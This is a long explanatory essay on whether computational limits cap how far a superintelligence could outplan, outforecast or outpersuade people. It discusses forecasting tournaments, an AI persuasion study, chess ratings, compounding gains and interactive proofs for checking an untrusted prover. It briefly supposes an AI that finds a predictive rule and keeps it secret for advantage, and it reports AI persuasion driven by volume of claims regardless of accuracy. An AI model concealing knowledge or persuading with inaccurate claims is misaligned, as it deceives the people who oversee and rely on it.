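However, an AI chief executive could revise its plan every day, as human executives do, rather than commit to a fixed tree of moves. It could gain from being faster and better informed at each revision. A human chief executive can use AI to do the same, so the AI's advantage depends partly on how much is lost when a person has to understand and approve each decision.

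### Whether the long run settles down

The AI alignment researcher Vanessa Kosoy objected that Barak and Edelman misapply chaos theory. In many chaotic systems, information about the present disappears because the system settles into a stable long-run pattern. For example, whatever the weather is today, the chance of rain on a day several years from now is roughly the usual one for the season. But wealth and technology have grown for centuries without settling into such a pattern. This growth must eventually stop for physical reasons, but Kosoy argues that humanity is far from that point, which leaves plenty of room for an AI to plan further ahead than people can.

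The effect of a choice that raises a company's growth rate becomes easier to see with time, even though nobody could predict the company's sales in a particular week 50 years ahead. If two companies start at the same size and one grows by 7 percent a year while the other grows by 5 percent, the first will be about 2.6 times as large as the second after 50 years.

Barak replied that the future has a predictable part and a chaotic part. The predictable part may keep growing, but a fairly simple rule captures it best, and over long periods the chaotic part is just noise. Complicated rules also tend to be more sensitive to noise. If a forecaster misjudges each relevant fact 10 percent of the time, a rule that depends on one fact is right 90 percent of the time, but a rule that depends on whether an odd number of 20 facts are true is right only about 51 percent of the time.

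Kosoy was not convinced that this holds in general. Processes run at many speeds, and the slow ones set the conditions for the fast ones. A planner can therefore plan the slow processes first and then work out the details. A city can choose the route of a railway decades ahead, set the timetable each year and deal with delays as they happen. Planning at a coarse level first like this works well when the levels don't interfere much with each other.

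Even if Barak is right that the best long-term rules are simple, they may be hard to find. Barak and Edelman point out that quantum mechanics took thousands of years to discover, yet universities now teach it to undergraduates. They argue that people could likewise follow an AI's reasoning without having been able to discover it, which favours the human executive with an AI adviser. But an AI that discovered such a rule and kept it secret would have a long-term advantage without needing elaborate strategies.

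### Controlling what cannot be predicted

A planner may also be able to control a system it can't predict. Nobody can predict which way a broomstick balanced on a fingertip will be leaning in ten seconds, but a person can keep it upright by watching it and continually moving their hand.

Suppose again that errors double every day. A ship that drifts one metre off course and makes no corrections would be over a billion metres off after 30 days, if nothing stopped the growth. If the crew can measure the ship's position to within a metre every day and steer back, the ship stays within about two metres of its course. The crew needs frequent measurements and enough power to correct the error before it grows too large, but doesn't need a 30-day forecast.

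Planners can also make a forecast unnecessary. An airline that can't predict the price of fuel can sign a contract that fixes it, and a hospital that can't predict power cuts can buy a generator. A superintelligence might therefore carry out long-term plans mainly by reacting quickly and preparing for many outcomes. This would require power over the system, which weather forecasters lack, and it becomes harder when other people or machines try to push the system in a different direction.

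### Questions the data can't answer

Information can also be insufficient in systems that aren't chaotic. In *A Decision Theoretic Perspective on Artificial Superintelligence*, the economists Dominitz and Manski (2025) examine identification problems, where uncertainty remains however large the sample becomes. Missing data are the most common cause.

Suppose 60 percent of the people in a survey answer a question, and half of those who answer support a policy. If we know nothing about the people who didn't answer, overall support could be anywhere from 30 percent (if they all oppose the policy) to 70 percent (if they all support it). Surveying a million people instead of a thousand doesn't narrow the range if 40 percent still don't answer. Election polls in the United States often have response rates below 2 percent, so on this reasoning they would be consistent with almost any result.

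An assumption about the people who didn't answer can narrow the range. If they are just like those who did, support is exactly 50 percent. If support differs between the two groups by at most ten percentage points, overall support is between 46 and 54 percent. But the survey can't show whether either assumption is true, and Dominitz and Manski warn that stronger assumptions make a conclusion more precise but less credible.

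The same problem affects decisions about what to do. A doctor who gives a patient one treatment never sees what would have happened with another. Randomised trials help, but some patients drop out or don't take the treatment they were assigned. Dominitz and Manski see no indication that AI systems built on current machine learning will handle such problems better than people do.

Dominitz and Manski describe a limit on what anyone can conclude from a given set of data, so it applies to a superintelligence as much as to a statistician, though the two might not have the same data. They note that other kinds of data can help, such as tax records for people who don't report their income in a survey, and a more capable system might be better at finding such records or designing experiments. Past results can also make an assumption more credible. Pollsters can compare their past polls with the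 actual votes, which is why polls are more useful than a response rate of 2 percent would suggest.

### Forecasting tournaments

Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton, argued in 2025 that people are already close to the limit of what is possible in forecasting and persuasion. If so, even a superintelligence could not do much better. AI has since improved enough at both that their claim can be partly tested.

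Hindustan Times' *Artificial intelligence now beats some of the best human forecasters* describes a 2015 study of superforecasters, the most accurate people in large forecasting tournaments. They could tell which events would happen 300 days ahead as reliably as ordinary forecasters could 60 days ahead. The limit on how far ahead events can be predicted is therefore well beyond the range of ordinary forecasters, though it might be close to that of the best.

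In September 2026 an AI system won the Metaculus Cup for the first time, and other AI systems came second and fifth. The Cup is a seasonal forecasting tournament with hundreds of entrants. Entrants forecast things such as the price of oil and the spread of a hantavirus outbreak, and earned the most points by being close to the right answer for longest. One man in Texas built the winning system in under 150 hours for a couple of thousand dollars. But the human entrants weren't necessarily the best in the world. Telling the Future's *Tetlock Among the Machines* (2026), by a forecaster who works with an AI forecasting company, compares such tournaments to exhibition matches.

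In direct comparisons, AI systems tie with selected experts. The Forecasting Research Institute reported in July 2026 that AI systems had probably reached parity with superforecasters on its ForecastBench test. *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results* (Wilson, 2026) compares a team of ten professional forecasters with a team of the ten best AI systems, or bots. The table shows the bots' average score per question, where zero means a tie and a negative score means the professionals did better.

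| Season | Bots' score against professionals |
|---|---|
| Third quarter of 2024 | −11.3 |
| Fourth quarter of 2024 | −8.9 |
| First quarter of 2025 | −17.7 |
| Second quarter of 2025 | −20.0 |
| Spring 2026 | −1.3 |
| Summer 2026 | −0.3 |

The summer difference was far too small to be statistically significant. Individually, four of the professionals still beat every bot.

These results don't refute Narayanan and Kapoor's claim. If the best human forecasters were close to the limit, AI would catch up with them and then stop improving. The last two seasons are consistent with that, but equally consistent with AI reaching the human level and continuing to improve. In February, Metaculus (2026) projected that AI would overtake its professional forecasters by mid-2027. A clear AI lead would count against the claim.

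AI already makes forecasts much faster and more cheaply than people do. A forecast from a team of superforecasters can cost more than $10,000 and take a week, whereas one AI company charges a few dollars and takes ten minutes. A planner that needs thousands of forecasts could therefore benefit from AI even if each forecast is no more accurate than a person's.

Planning requires a different kind of forecast from most tournament questions, though, because a planner choosing between two actions needs to know what would happen after each. According to Astral Codex Ten's *The AI Forecasting Agenda*, the Forecasting Research Institute had found about a year earlier that AI did significantly worse on conditional questions, such as how an election result would change the chance of a stock market crash. Experts told the blog's author that AI was probably still worse than top superforecasters at these.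 Even a correct conditional forecast can mislead a planner. If recessions make voters switch parties, for example, a change of government will tend to coincide with a weak economy without having caused it.

The Metaculus Cup also covers only about four months, so it doesn't test forecasts over several years, where Barak and Edelman expect skill to matter least. A forecaster at one AI company told the Hindustan Times that people still do better than AI at that range, but good AI forecasters haven't existed long enough for anyone to check.

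### Persuading people

The evidence on persuasion gives less support to the claim that people are near the limit. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) reports four experiments with 6,923 participants and almost 19,000 conversations. In the first three, participants rated their agreement with a British policy proposal from 0 to 100, discussed it by text message with a person or an AI, and rated it again. The conversations typically lasted about 14 minutes.

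The human persuaders included ordinary people, the winners of a persuasion tournament with 1,154 entrants, professional canvassers, and debaters who had reached at least the semifinals of a major international competition. The debaters chose the topics, were paid to prepare for about eight hours, and could win up to £1,000. The table shows how much each group changed people's opinions, compared with a chat about something unrelated.

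| Persuader | Shift in agreement (points) |
|---|---|
| Ordinary people | 4.7 |
| Professional canvassers | 6.9 |
| Tournament winners | 7.2 |
| Elite debaters | 8.3 |
| Elite debaters after coaching | 9.7 |
| AI | about 13 |

For the coaching, 43 of the debaters spent eight hours practising against the AI and studying what it would have written in their place. They trailed the AI in the same experiment by 6.0 points before the coaching and by 4.1 after it. None of the 275 people in the first two experiments was reliably more persuasive than the AI.

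The AI's advantage seems to come from quantity. It wrote 294 words per reply almost instantly, while the debaters took about 95 seconds to write 54. When Hackenburg and colleagues limited the AI to human speed and length, it did as well as the coached debaters. The limit also cut the factual claims it made per conversation from about 37 to 12. Across all the groups, the number of claims predicted persuasiveness well, and inaccurate claims persuaded people about as well as accurate ones.

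So people were not close to the limit of persuasion by text, but only because they can't write fast enough. The experiments give no sign that the AI found better arguments than people could. Barak and Edelman had doubted that intelligence would help much with manipulating people, and compared it to trying to talk a dog out of a bone. They may be right about the quality of arguments, but the AI's speed still made it more persuasive.

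In the fourth experiment, participants could give some or all of a £1 bonus to the charity Save the Children. Compared with an unrelated chat, the AI raised the average donation by 21 pence and professional canvassers raised it by 7 pence. The canvassers came from a company that had raised money for the same charity for years. The experiments didn't test whether the AI could persuade somebody to act against their own interests, which is very different from persuading them to donate up to £1.

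Most of the effect also faded. Hackenburg and colleagues recontacted participants from the first three experiments five to ten months later. Among those who replied, the AI's effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the human persuaders' effect was no longer detectable. When participants in the fourth experiment made a new donation decision about four and a half months afterward, neither the AI nor the human persuaders had a detectable effect. A plan that depended on keeping people persuaded for years would probably require repeated conversations with them, which an AI could hold far more cheaply than a team of canvassers could.

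## Whether small gains in ability give small advantages

Even if computational limits mean that the best possible planner can look only a little further ahead than a capable human, the argument for a cap on superintelligence depends on two more premises. Slightly better planning must earn only slightly greater rewards, and slightly greater rewards must make little difference in the long run.

In chess, looking slightly further ahead can give a large advantage. Test results for the chess engine Stockfish, reproduced in *Newer and older results showing the average depth for games at fishtest* (2023), imply that in very fast games, eight times as much thinking time raises its rating by almost 400 points. That is enough to score about 90 percent against a copy without the extra time. According to the Stockfish project's FAQ, the engine prunes so heavily that in deep searches it examines only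 about 1.5 options per half-move (a move by one player). At that rate, eight times as much searching adds about five half-moves, so seeing two or three moves further makes an even match very one-sided. The benefit is smaller in slower games, where a 1 percent increase in speed adds 1.4 rating points instead of 2.1.

### Winning without perfect play

No engine plays perfect chess. The Stockfish project reported that version 18, released in 2026, gained up to 46 Elo points over version 17, which would have been impossible if version 17 had been perfect. Stockfish's heavy pruning also makes it miss some short forced checkmates that a simple program examining every move would find. It is still stronger than any human, even on old or cheap hardware.

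Perfect knowledge of chess endgames hardly helps a strong chess engine. Endgame tables record the correct result of every position with six or fewer pieces. According to *Useful data*, a page of Stockfish test results, access to these tables added 14.5 points to version 6's rating but only 2.7 to version 15's.

In an online discussion of Gwern's essay, a commenter who studies complexity theory and posts as lazygraduatestudent argued that even a quantum computer made from the entire galaxy might never work out who wins from a randomly chosen Go position. But a program can easily beat human players without solving that problem, because the humans can't solve it either. Gwern replied that this leaves the original argument open, because someone could still claim that a problem too hard for everyone makes everyone equally powerful. That claim is false for chess and Go, as actual games show, but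 the programs aren't unbeatable. In 2023 Kellin Pelrine, a strong amateur, beat a leading Go program in 14 of 15 games with a tactic that another program had discovered.

Small differences in skill matter so much in these games because a player makes many moves and one bad move can lose the game. Suppose each side makes 40 moves and the first serious mistake decides the game. One player avoids serious mistakes on 97 percent of moves, and the other on 99.7 percent. The second player wins about 67 percent of games, loses about 7 percent and draws the rest. A difference of less than three percentage points per move produces about ten times as many wins as losses.

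The difference may also be hard to see during play. After the second game of AlphaGo's 2016 match against the Go champion Lee Sedol, Yudkowsky suggested that the program's games looked even to human players until it won (*Eliezer Yudkowsky on AlphaGo’s Wins*, 2016). He later added that AlphaGo's loss in the fourth game at least partly invalidated his analysis.

### From ratings to matches

The Elo system predicts results from the difference between two players' ratings. If player A has rating R_A and player B has rating R_B, A's expected score per game is

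E = 1 / (1 + 10^((R_B − R_A)/400))

*Complexity no Bar to AI* applies the Elo formula to the chess engine Komodo, rated 3358 in 2016, and Magnus Carlsen, whose peak rating of 2882 is the highest any person has reached. The difference is 476 points, so Komodo's expected score per game is 1 / (1 + 10^(−1.19)), or about 0.94, where a win counts as 1 and a draw as one half.

If we treat 0.94 as Komodo's chance of winning each game, it wins about 99.8 percent of best-of-five matches, because it has to lose three games to lose a match. The table shows the same calculation for smaller differences.

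| Rating difference | Expected score per game | Chance of winning best of five, without draws |
|---|---|---|
| 46 | 0.57 | 62 percent |
| 100 | 0.64 | 75 percent |
| 200 | 0.76 | 91 percent |
| 476 | 0.94 | 99.8 percent |

The last column is idealised, because an expected score includes draws. Komodo would also have an expected score of 0.94 if it won 88 percent of its games and drew the other 12 percent. Carlsen could then avoid losing the match only by drawing all five games, which would happen about once in 40,000 matches.

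The ratings are also uncertain. Engines and people mostly earn their ratings against separate groups of opponents, and Stockfish's developers warn against comparing ratings from different groups. To measure the gap between a person and an engine properly, the person would have to play the engine until they had at least a handful of wins and draws. The developers consider this almost impossible now.

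### Advantages that build up

A small improvement can also have a large effect outside games. *Complexity no Bar to AI* gives the example of shipping companies, whose profits are only a few percent of their revenue. If a company takes in 100 million dollars and spends 97 million, cutting its costs by 1 percent raises its profit by almost a third.

If the company reinvests that profit, the advantage grows. Suppose every decision multiplies a planner's resources, and one planner's multiplier is always 1 percent larger than its rival's. After one decision the better planner is only 1 percent ahead, but after 100 it has 2.7 times as much as its rival, and after 1,000 it has about 21,000 times as much. The advantage would usually stop growing sooner, since no company can sell to more than the whole market, but by then the better planner could control most of it.

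Advantages can also multiply across the stages of a single project. Gwern suggests that a scientist's output may depend on motivation times intelligence times creativity. If a project has ten such factors and an AI is 10 percent better at each, its output is about 2.6 times as large.

Small gains in accuracy per step also greatly increase the length of the tasks a model can complete, but earlier mistakes can make later ones more likely. *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns* (Sinha, Arun and colleagues, 2025) gave models a list of words, each with a number, and asked them to keep a running total as new words came in. When the researchers put wrong totals into the record of a model's earlier answers, the model made more mistakes afterwards. Larger models had the same problem, but models that reasoned before answering did not.

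### Speed and copies

An AI can also get more done without solving larger problems. If it plans no further ahead than a human engineer but works 20 times as fast, 500 copies can do 10,000 years' worth of engineering in a year. This works best when the copies can work separately, as in checking a million contracts. Speed alone can also matter. Gwern suggests that slightly faster reactions might be enough for self-driving cars to push human drivers out of the market.

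Copies help much less with a single hard search. A million copies that divide the search can look no further ahead than one planner with a million times the computing power.

| Options per step | Extra steps from a million copies |
|---|---|
| 10 | 6 |
| 2 | about 20 |
| 1.5 | about 34 |

These figures assume that the copies never duplicate work and lose no time combining their results. In the Stockfish tests, eight processor threads working together beat one thread by 327 points, but lost by 66 points to one thread given eight times as long. Separate machines may have to wait for one another, which a single faster machine avoids by doing their work in turn. If five days of a 100-day project consist of steps that must follow one another, no number of copies can finish it more than 20 times as fast.

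*Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems* (Kim, Gu and colleagues, 2025) compared single AI agents with teams given the same total computing budget. The best type of team did 80.8 percent better than a single agent at financial analysis, which its members could divide. On a planning game where each step depended on earlier ones, every type of team did 39 to 70 percent worse than a single agent. The members had to split the budget and could share only part of what they knew. Because the total budget was fixed, the experiment measured the effect of dividing the work, not the benefit of adding more agents.

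Adding agents doesn't reliably help either. *Beyond Sequential Interaction* (2026) tested agents that operate a computer through its screen. Teams of three and five each completed two tasks that a single worker missed, but failed at three that the single worker completed. The main benefit of extra workers was speed. In *Rethinking Inference-Time Scaling in Local Computer-Use Agents* (2026), generating more candidate plans made a two-stage agent more accurate, but the gains grew more slowly than the computing used. A simpler single agent was still more accurate and used far fewer tokens.

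Sinha and colleagues found that taking a majority vote among several runs of a model only slightly increased the number of steps it could carry out, and didn't reproduce the gains from using a larger model. Voting worked much better in the million-step Tower of Hanoi experiment, which used a separate vote for each move.

### When the advantage stays small

Some tasks have a ceiling that people can reach. Two careful players always draw at noughts and crosses, so a superintelligence could not beat a careful person within the rules. Chess has a higher ceiling, but its effect is visible in how often strong players draw. The Spectator contrasts a 20-game match from an earlier era, in which 75 percent of games had a winner, with Carlsen's five world championship matches, in which fewer than 25 percent did. It attributes the change to modern players making far fewer mistakes. Engines draw with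 each other even more often, so one major engine tournament starts games from unbalanced positions.

The ceiling on performance in a game depends on its rules being enforced. *rich domain* ranks tasks by how hard it is for people to search through all the best strategies or rule out unexpected ones. Noughts and crosses on paper is at the easy end, but noughts and crosses in the real world ranks above chess and Go, because a real player could bribe or distract the opponent. People can also misjudge how close they are to a ceiling. In Yudkowsky's story *The Tale of the Top-Tier Intellect*, a character considers himself one of the top chess players in his town, although most other residents would name someone else as its champion.

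An advantage also shrinks if opponents have similar tools. Correspondence chess players may use engines and take days over a move. *Artificial intelligence and correspondence chess*, by a veteran player, describes how competitive the game was before strong engines. Hans Berliner won the fifth world championship with 12 more wins than losses, three points ahead of the field. Wins are now rare at the top level because both sides can have an engine check every move. People with AI advisers might limit a superintelligence's advantage in the same way, as Barak and Edelman expect in business. But they would need advisers of similar strength and would have to follow their advice. Gwern notes that by 2018 a human partner no longer improved a chess engine's performance.

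Luck matters most when there are few rounds. A side that wins 52 percent of rounds has about a 62 percent chance of being ahead after 100 rounds and about an 89 percent chance after 1,000. A superintelligence with a small advantage would therefore gain little from one decision, but it could gain a great deal from thousands of similar ones.

A large enough difference in resources can also outweigh a difference in skill. The Intrinsic Perspective's *Superintelligence faces a no-win scenario* argues that ordinary people can often beat a superintelligence through luck or small asymmetries. In chess, for example, an engine that starts without its queen may lose to a strong player. The essay adds that many human problems have no solutions orders of magnitude more efficient than the ones people already use. But a better planner may not need such solutions if its gains accumulate. If the planner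 whose decisions are 1 percent better starts with a hundredth of its rival's resources, it catches up after about 463 decisions. That takes almost nine years at one decision a week, or 15 months at one a day. This assumes the rival doesn't use its greater resources to stop the planner first.

If gains don't accumulate, the planner never catches up. A taxi driver who finds routes 1 percent shorter saves 1 percent on the thousandth journey, just as on the first. The driver's advantage grows only if the savings pay for something that improves later journeys or allows more of them, such as a second taxi.

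### Beating people and achieving any aim

A planner can be far better than any human at a task and still be unable to do it perfectly. lazygraduatestudent agrees that a superintelligence would dominate people even at hard problems, but argues that it would not be omnipotent. Suppose two people communicate only through simple devices that can edit and encrypt text but can't install other software. If the encryption is sound, even a superintelligence could not read their messages without getting access to one of the devices.

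Gwern replied that attackers routinely go after the devices instead of the encryption, and that knowing how to defend the devices doesn't mean people will manage to do it. People who know they should buy low and sell high still lose money on the stock market. The encryption would still stop the superintelligence from reading the messages directly, but people would have to protect the devices from something that might be better than they are at finding weaknesses.

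Computational hardness can protect people in a contest if they can make their opponent solve a sufficiently hard problem. In most contests, though, neither side has to solve the hard problem completely. Scheduling an airline's flights to earn the most money is NP-hard in most versions, and lazygraduatestudent expects even an AI's timetables to remain far from optimal. But the AI can still take passengers from other airlines if its timetable is better than theirs.

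## Whether a superintelligence would differ from humans in kind

In his 2014 book *Superintelligence*, the philosopher Nick Bostrom distinguished three possible forms of superintelligence. A speed superintelligence does everything a human mind can do, but much faster. A collective superintelligence consists of many smaller minds that together far outperform any existing mind or organisation. A quality superintelligence is at least as fast as a person and vastly smarter, in roughly the way people are smarter than other animals.

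Barak and Edelman restate these forms in computing terms, with speed as a processor's clock rate and a collective as many processors working at once. They find "quality" poorly defined and suppose it would emerge once speed and the number of processors passed certain thresholds.

Speed and numbers are matters of degree, so a difference in kind must mean something else. It could mean that a superintelligence can compute things no person could compute even with unlimited time, or do things that would take a person longer than a lifetime. It could also mean that a superintelligence can complete long chains of reasoning that no crowd of people could complete by a deadline, or find answers that people could never understand.

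### What a person could compute in principle

Anyone who can read a symbol, write another in its place and follow a finite list of rules can imitate any Turing machine, and so carry out any computation, given enough paper and time. The physicist David Deutsch argues that people are universal in this sense, so an artificial mind could surpass them only in speed and memory.

As far as anyone knows, a superintelligence could not avoid this conclusion by using exotic physics. Fox (2024), in *On Formally Undecidable Traits of Intelligent Machines*, defends the physical Church-Turing thesis, which holds that a Turing machine can compute anything that any physical system can. A quantum computer can simulate any quantum system, and an ordinary computer can simulate a quantum computer, though it may take exponentially longer. So if quantum mechanics describes everything in the universe, an ordinary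 computer can simulate all of it. In Fox's example, someone encodes a message in entangled particles, throws them into a black hole and decodes the radiation that comes out. If the thesis is right, a Turing machine could compute the same result.

The thesis isn't a theorem, and a future theory of physics could overturn it. It also doesn't cover how much computation a problem requires. Fox notes that an intelligent machine could still reduce that amount, as quantum computers do for factoring.

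Barak and Edelman apply the idea of computational universality to human history. In a cellular automaton, each cell of a grid stores very little and reacts only to its neighbours, but a large enough grid can run any program. They argue that once a system is universal, its total resources, rather than the complexity of its parts, limit what it can do. People seem to have crossed a similar threshold that other animals did not. Since the scientific revolution, economic output has grown roughly 10,000-fold and the distances people can measure in space roughly a trillion-fold, though people's brains are much the same as those of hunter-gatherers. On this view, the crucial difference between Newton and Archimedes is that Newton lived later and had more to build on. Barak and Edelman doubt that AI will cross a second threshold that puts it as far above people as people are above other animals.

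Gwern's *Complexity no Bar to AI* addresses whether a superintelligence would differ from humans in kind by imagining an ant with galaxies of notebooks and billions of years to fill them. Such an ant could perhaps come to understand human civilisation, but none will ever exist. The understanding would also be in the notebooks rather than in the ant, and somebody would have had to teach the ant how to use them. Similarly, a person who carried out an AI's program by hand could produce all of its answers without understanding any of them.

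Kosoy made a related objection about efficiency. One universal computer may be vastly faster than another that can run the same programs, and one learning method may need far more examples than another that can learn the same things. She sees no reason to think that evolution brought human brains close to the limit in either respect. AI systems might also work together better than people do, because people exchange information slowly and often distrust one another. Barak replied that the fair comparison is with people who have AI tools for work that needs speed and memory. Kosoy doubted that a person with such tools would be equivalent to a scaled-up person.

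An argument by Aaronson shows how little universality rules out. He supposes that two people exchange at most 10^20 bits before one of them concludes that the other is conscious. A table could list every possible conversation up to that length and give the next reply for each. A program using this table would converse exactly like a person. The table would not fit in the observable universe, but it is finite, so the behaviour is computable. Aaronson uses this argument against people who claim that no computer could pass for human.

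A table could list everything a superintelligence might observe over a century and its response in each case, and a clerk with the table could match its behavior. If computability can't separate the two, a useful distinction has to involve the resources each needs.

### What a person could compute in a lifetime

Aaronson argues that the gap between polynomial and exponential cost is the philosophically interesting one. Smaller gaps, such as between n steps and 2n, depend too much on technology. The gap between finite and infinite computation is too coarse to capture differences that matter, such as whether someone can find a solution or only check it.

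Aaronson gives the example of prime numbers. In 2011, the largest known prime was 2^43,112,609 − 1. A larger one exists, and a simple program would eventually find the next prime, but nobody would call that prime "known". He suggests that this is because we have an efficient method for writing out the 2011 prime but none that provably finds the next one.

A much smaller gap can still put a task out of a person's reach. Someone carrying out a program by hand at one operation per second, for 2,000 hours a year over a 50-year working life, would complete 360 million operations.

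| Computation | Operations | Working lives by hand |
|---|---|---|
| n steps, for n = 1,000,000 | 1 million | 0.003 (about seven weeks) |
| a small language model processing a 17-token prompt | 109 billion | about 300 |
| n squared steps, for n = 1,000,000 | 1 trillion | about 2,800 |
| 2^n steps, for n = 60 | 1.2 × 10^18 | about 3 billion |

The figure for the language model is the one Sikka and Sikka reported for Llama-3.2-3B. A person could in principle compute what this model computes, but would need about 300 working lives to process one short prompt. The first and third rows differ only polynomially, yet one takes a summer of work and the other would have taken longer than recorded history.

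The comparison depends on what tools the person may use. Aaronson asks why pencil and paper should count as part of a person's ability if a computer doesn't. A laptop that performs a billion operations per second would finish the third computation in about 17 minutes, but the fourth would take more than 36 years. Adding ten to n would raise the time for the fourth to about 37,000 years.

One way of reasoning can take exponentially fewer steps than another. Aaronson's example is the pigeonhole principle, which says that 1,001 pigeons can't fit into 1,000 holes if each hole holds only one. A person sees this at once by counting. But if the statement is written as a logical formula, a standard satisfiability program tries one arrangement of pigeons after another. Researchers have proved, without relying on any conjecture, that large classes of such programs need exponentially many steps. With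 enough pigeons, no feasible increase in speed would make up for the lack of a counting argument.

On some problems, people may be like the satisfiability program and miss a simple reason that a superintelligence would see. The proof doesn't show this, because it covers only programs restricted to certain kinds of reasoning step, and nobody has shown that people are restricted in a similar way. Counting is also easy to add to a program, and an exponential advantage that comes from a simple idea like this lasts only until others learn the idea.

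### One fast mind and many slow ones

Some tasks are easy to divide among many people. To add up 1,024 numbers, 512 people can each add two of them, then 256 people can each add two of the results, and so on. They finish in ten rounds, whereas one person would need 1,023 additions in a row.

Other tasks seem to need their steps done one after another. In 1999 the cryptographer Ron Rivest published a puzzle that requires squaring a number almost 80 trillion times. After each squaring, the solver divides by a fixed number of more than 600 digits and keeps the remainder. Rivest expected this to take 35 years. Bernard Fabrot, a programmer, finished in 2019 after about three and a half years on an ordinary computer. Another group, using specially programmed chips, was close to finishing after about two months.

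A million computers like Fabrot's would have been little help, because each squaring starts from the result of the last. Rivest, however, knew the two prime numbers whose product is the divisor, so he could skip almost all of the squarings and work out the answer quickly.

Nobody has proved that solvers without those primes can't find a shortcut that uses many computers at once. Nor has anyone proved that P-complete problems, such as working out the output of a large network of logic gates, lack such a shortcut. If many processors could solve even one P-complete problem dramatically faster, they could do the same for every problem in P. Theorists expect that they can't, but this is unproven, as is the claim that P differs from NP.

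For one simple type of circuit, there is a proof that limiting the number of layers can exponentially increase the number of gates needed. The circuit consists of AND and OR gates, which may take any number of inputs, and NOT gates, which reverse a signal. Suppose it has to determine whether an odd number of its n inputs are 1, a property called parity. With only two layers of AND and OR gates, it needs at least 2^(n−1) gates, or about 6 × 10^29 for 100 inputs. A deeper circuit can combine the inputs in pairs, then combine the results in pairs, and so on. For 100 inputs, this takes only 99 small comparisons in seven rounds.

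Johan Håstad proved in 1986 that any fixed number of layers has the same problem. With d layers, the number of gates must grow roughly as

2^(n^(1/(d−1)))

For a million inputs, ignoring constant factors in the exponent, this is about 2^1,000 gates with three layers and 2^100 with four. Each extra layer saves an enormous number of gates, so widening the circuit is a very poor substitute for deepening it.

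A group of people can't always do the work of a speed superintelligence by the same deadline, however large the group is. Suppose a project needs 10,000 discoveries, each of which depends on the one before and takes a person a day. The project would take about 27 years, even if more people joined. A mind that worked 1,000 times as fast would finish in ten days. With enough memory, that mind could also replace up to 1,000 separate workers by doing their jobs in turn, so a speed superintelligence can do the work of a collective. Copies of an AI working together are limited in the same way as groups of people, because they also have to finish each step before starting one that depends on it.

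Comparing brains with shallow circuits is less convincing. A neuron takes several milliseconds to respond, so a judgement made in half a second can involve only about 100 sequential steps, much like a computation in a wide, shallow circuit. But brains also feed their activity back into themselves, and people can think for years, write down their results and pass them on. Their reasoning is therefore limited by time rather than by a fixed number of layers.

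Håstad's theorem also doesn't cover gates that take a majority vote, which resemble neurons more closely than AND and OR gates do. Small circuits of majority gates can compute parity in very few layers, and nobody has proved a comparable limit for them beyond the shallowest cases. Real projects are rarely a single chain of discoveries. If most of the day spent on each discovery goes into trying ideas that fail, 1,000 people can try different ideas at once and may finish that step in minutes.

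### Checking an answer that nobody else could find

People may be able to use a superintelligence's answers even if they could never have found them. In an example Aaronson borrows from the philosopher Robert Stalnaker, most people can confirm fairly quickly that 43 × 37 is 1,591, but would struggle to find the prime factors of 1,591. Solutions to problems in NP are all easy to check, though many of the problems seem hard to solve. Aaronson writes that if P equalled NP, it would be as if anyone able to appreciate a great symphony could also compose one.

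Some true statements seem to have no short proof of this kind. Suppose someone claims that two networks of 10,000 points have different structures, so that no relabelling of the points turns one into the other. Trying every relabelling is hopeless. Aaronson reports strong evidence that such claims have short proofs when they are true, but nobody has proved that they always do. Oded Goldreich, Silvio Micali and Avi Wigderson found that a checker can ask questions instead. Aaronson describes their method with a king, Arthur, and an all-powerful wizard, Merlin, whom Arthur doesn't trust:

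1. Arthur secretly picks one of the two networks and shuffles its labels.
2. He shows Merlin the shuffled network and asks which one it came from.
3. If the networks really differ, Merlin can always tell. If they have the same structure, he can only guess, and is wrong half the time.

The chance of Merlin answering 100 such questions correctly by luck is about one in 10^30. Merlin must not be able to see which network Arthur picked, or he could cheat. Arthur learns nothing about why the networks differ, since Merlin tells him only what he already knew.

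IP is the class of problems for which a checker with polynomial time and random numbers can verify "yes" answers by questioning an untrusted prover of unlimited power. In 1990 Adi Shamir, building on work by Fortnow and others, proved that IP = PSPACE, which means that every problem in PSPACE can be checked this way. Such a checker could therefore verify who wins from a given position of noughts and crosses on a huge board, even though a proof that listed every reply would be exponentially long.

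The method turns logic into algebra. If 1 stands for true and 0 for false, the formula "x or y" becomes x + y − xy, which is 1 when either variable is 1 and 0 when both are 0. Adding up its values over all four combinations of x and y gives 3, the number of combinations that make the formula true. The algebraic version also has a value when x is some other number, such as 7, so the checker can look for a lie at far more points.

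Suppose a prover falsely claims that the total is 4. The checker asks for the total as a formula in x alone, with the values for y = 0 and y = 1 added together. The true formula is x + 1. Its values at x = 0 and x = 1 are 1 and 2, which add up to 3, so the prover has to send a false formula, such as 2x + 1, whose values add up to 4.

The checker now picks a random number for x, say 7. The false formula gives 15 instead of the correct 8. The prover must defend this new false claim by sending a formula in y whose values at 0 and 1 add up to 15, such as y + 7. The checker then picks a random y, say 5. The prover's formula gives 12, but when the checker evaluates the original expression at x = 7 and y = 5, it gets 7 + 5 − 35 = −23, so it rejects the prover's claim.

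A false formula can agree with the true one at only a few values. In this example both formulas are straight lines, which cross at most once, so if the checker picks at random from a billion numbers, the prover has at most about a two-in-a-billion chance of escaping detection. With n variables, the prover must add up 2^n cases, while the checker needs only n rounds of questions and evaluates the expression at a single point. Shamir's proof extends the idea to games, in which one player needs a good move against every reply, and adds a way to keep the formulas short.

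Aaronson describes a method that goes further by checking one prover's answers against another's, as a detective questions two suspects in separate cells. Provers who can't communicate can convince a checker of anything in NEXP, including who wins generalised chess with no limit on the number of moves. The PCP theorem also shows that any formal proof can be rewritten so that a checker can become confident in it after reading only 10 or 20 randomly chosen bits.

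These methods all need an exact statement to check. People can't turn the claim that a plan will make a country richer over 20 years into a formula until they agree on a model of the country. The prover may also need an impossible amount of computation. Even when the methods work, they may give people confidence in an answer without helping them understand it.

### Chess endings without an explanation

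Chess endgame tables already contain correct answers that people can't explain. They are examples of the giant lookup table that are small enough to build. The tables with exactly seven pieces on the board cover about 424 trillion positions. The most compact version is 18.4 terabytes, or about a third of a bit per position, so the results are very regular. But a person reading one book a day, at a megabyte of text per book, would still need about 50,000 years to read that version.

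In some chess positions, one side can force checkmate, but it takes more than 500 moves against the best defence. Nobody knows a short set of rules for winning these positions. For long stretches, even strong players can't tell how the position is improving.

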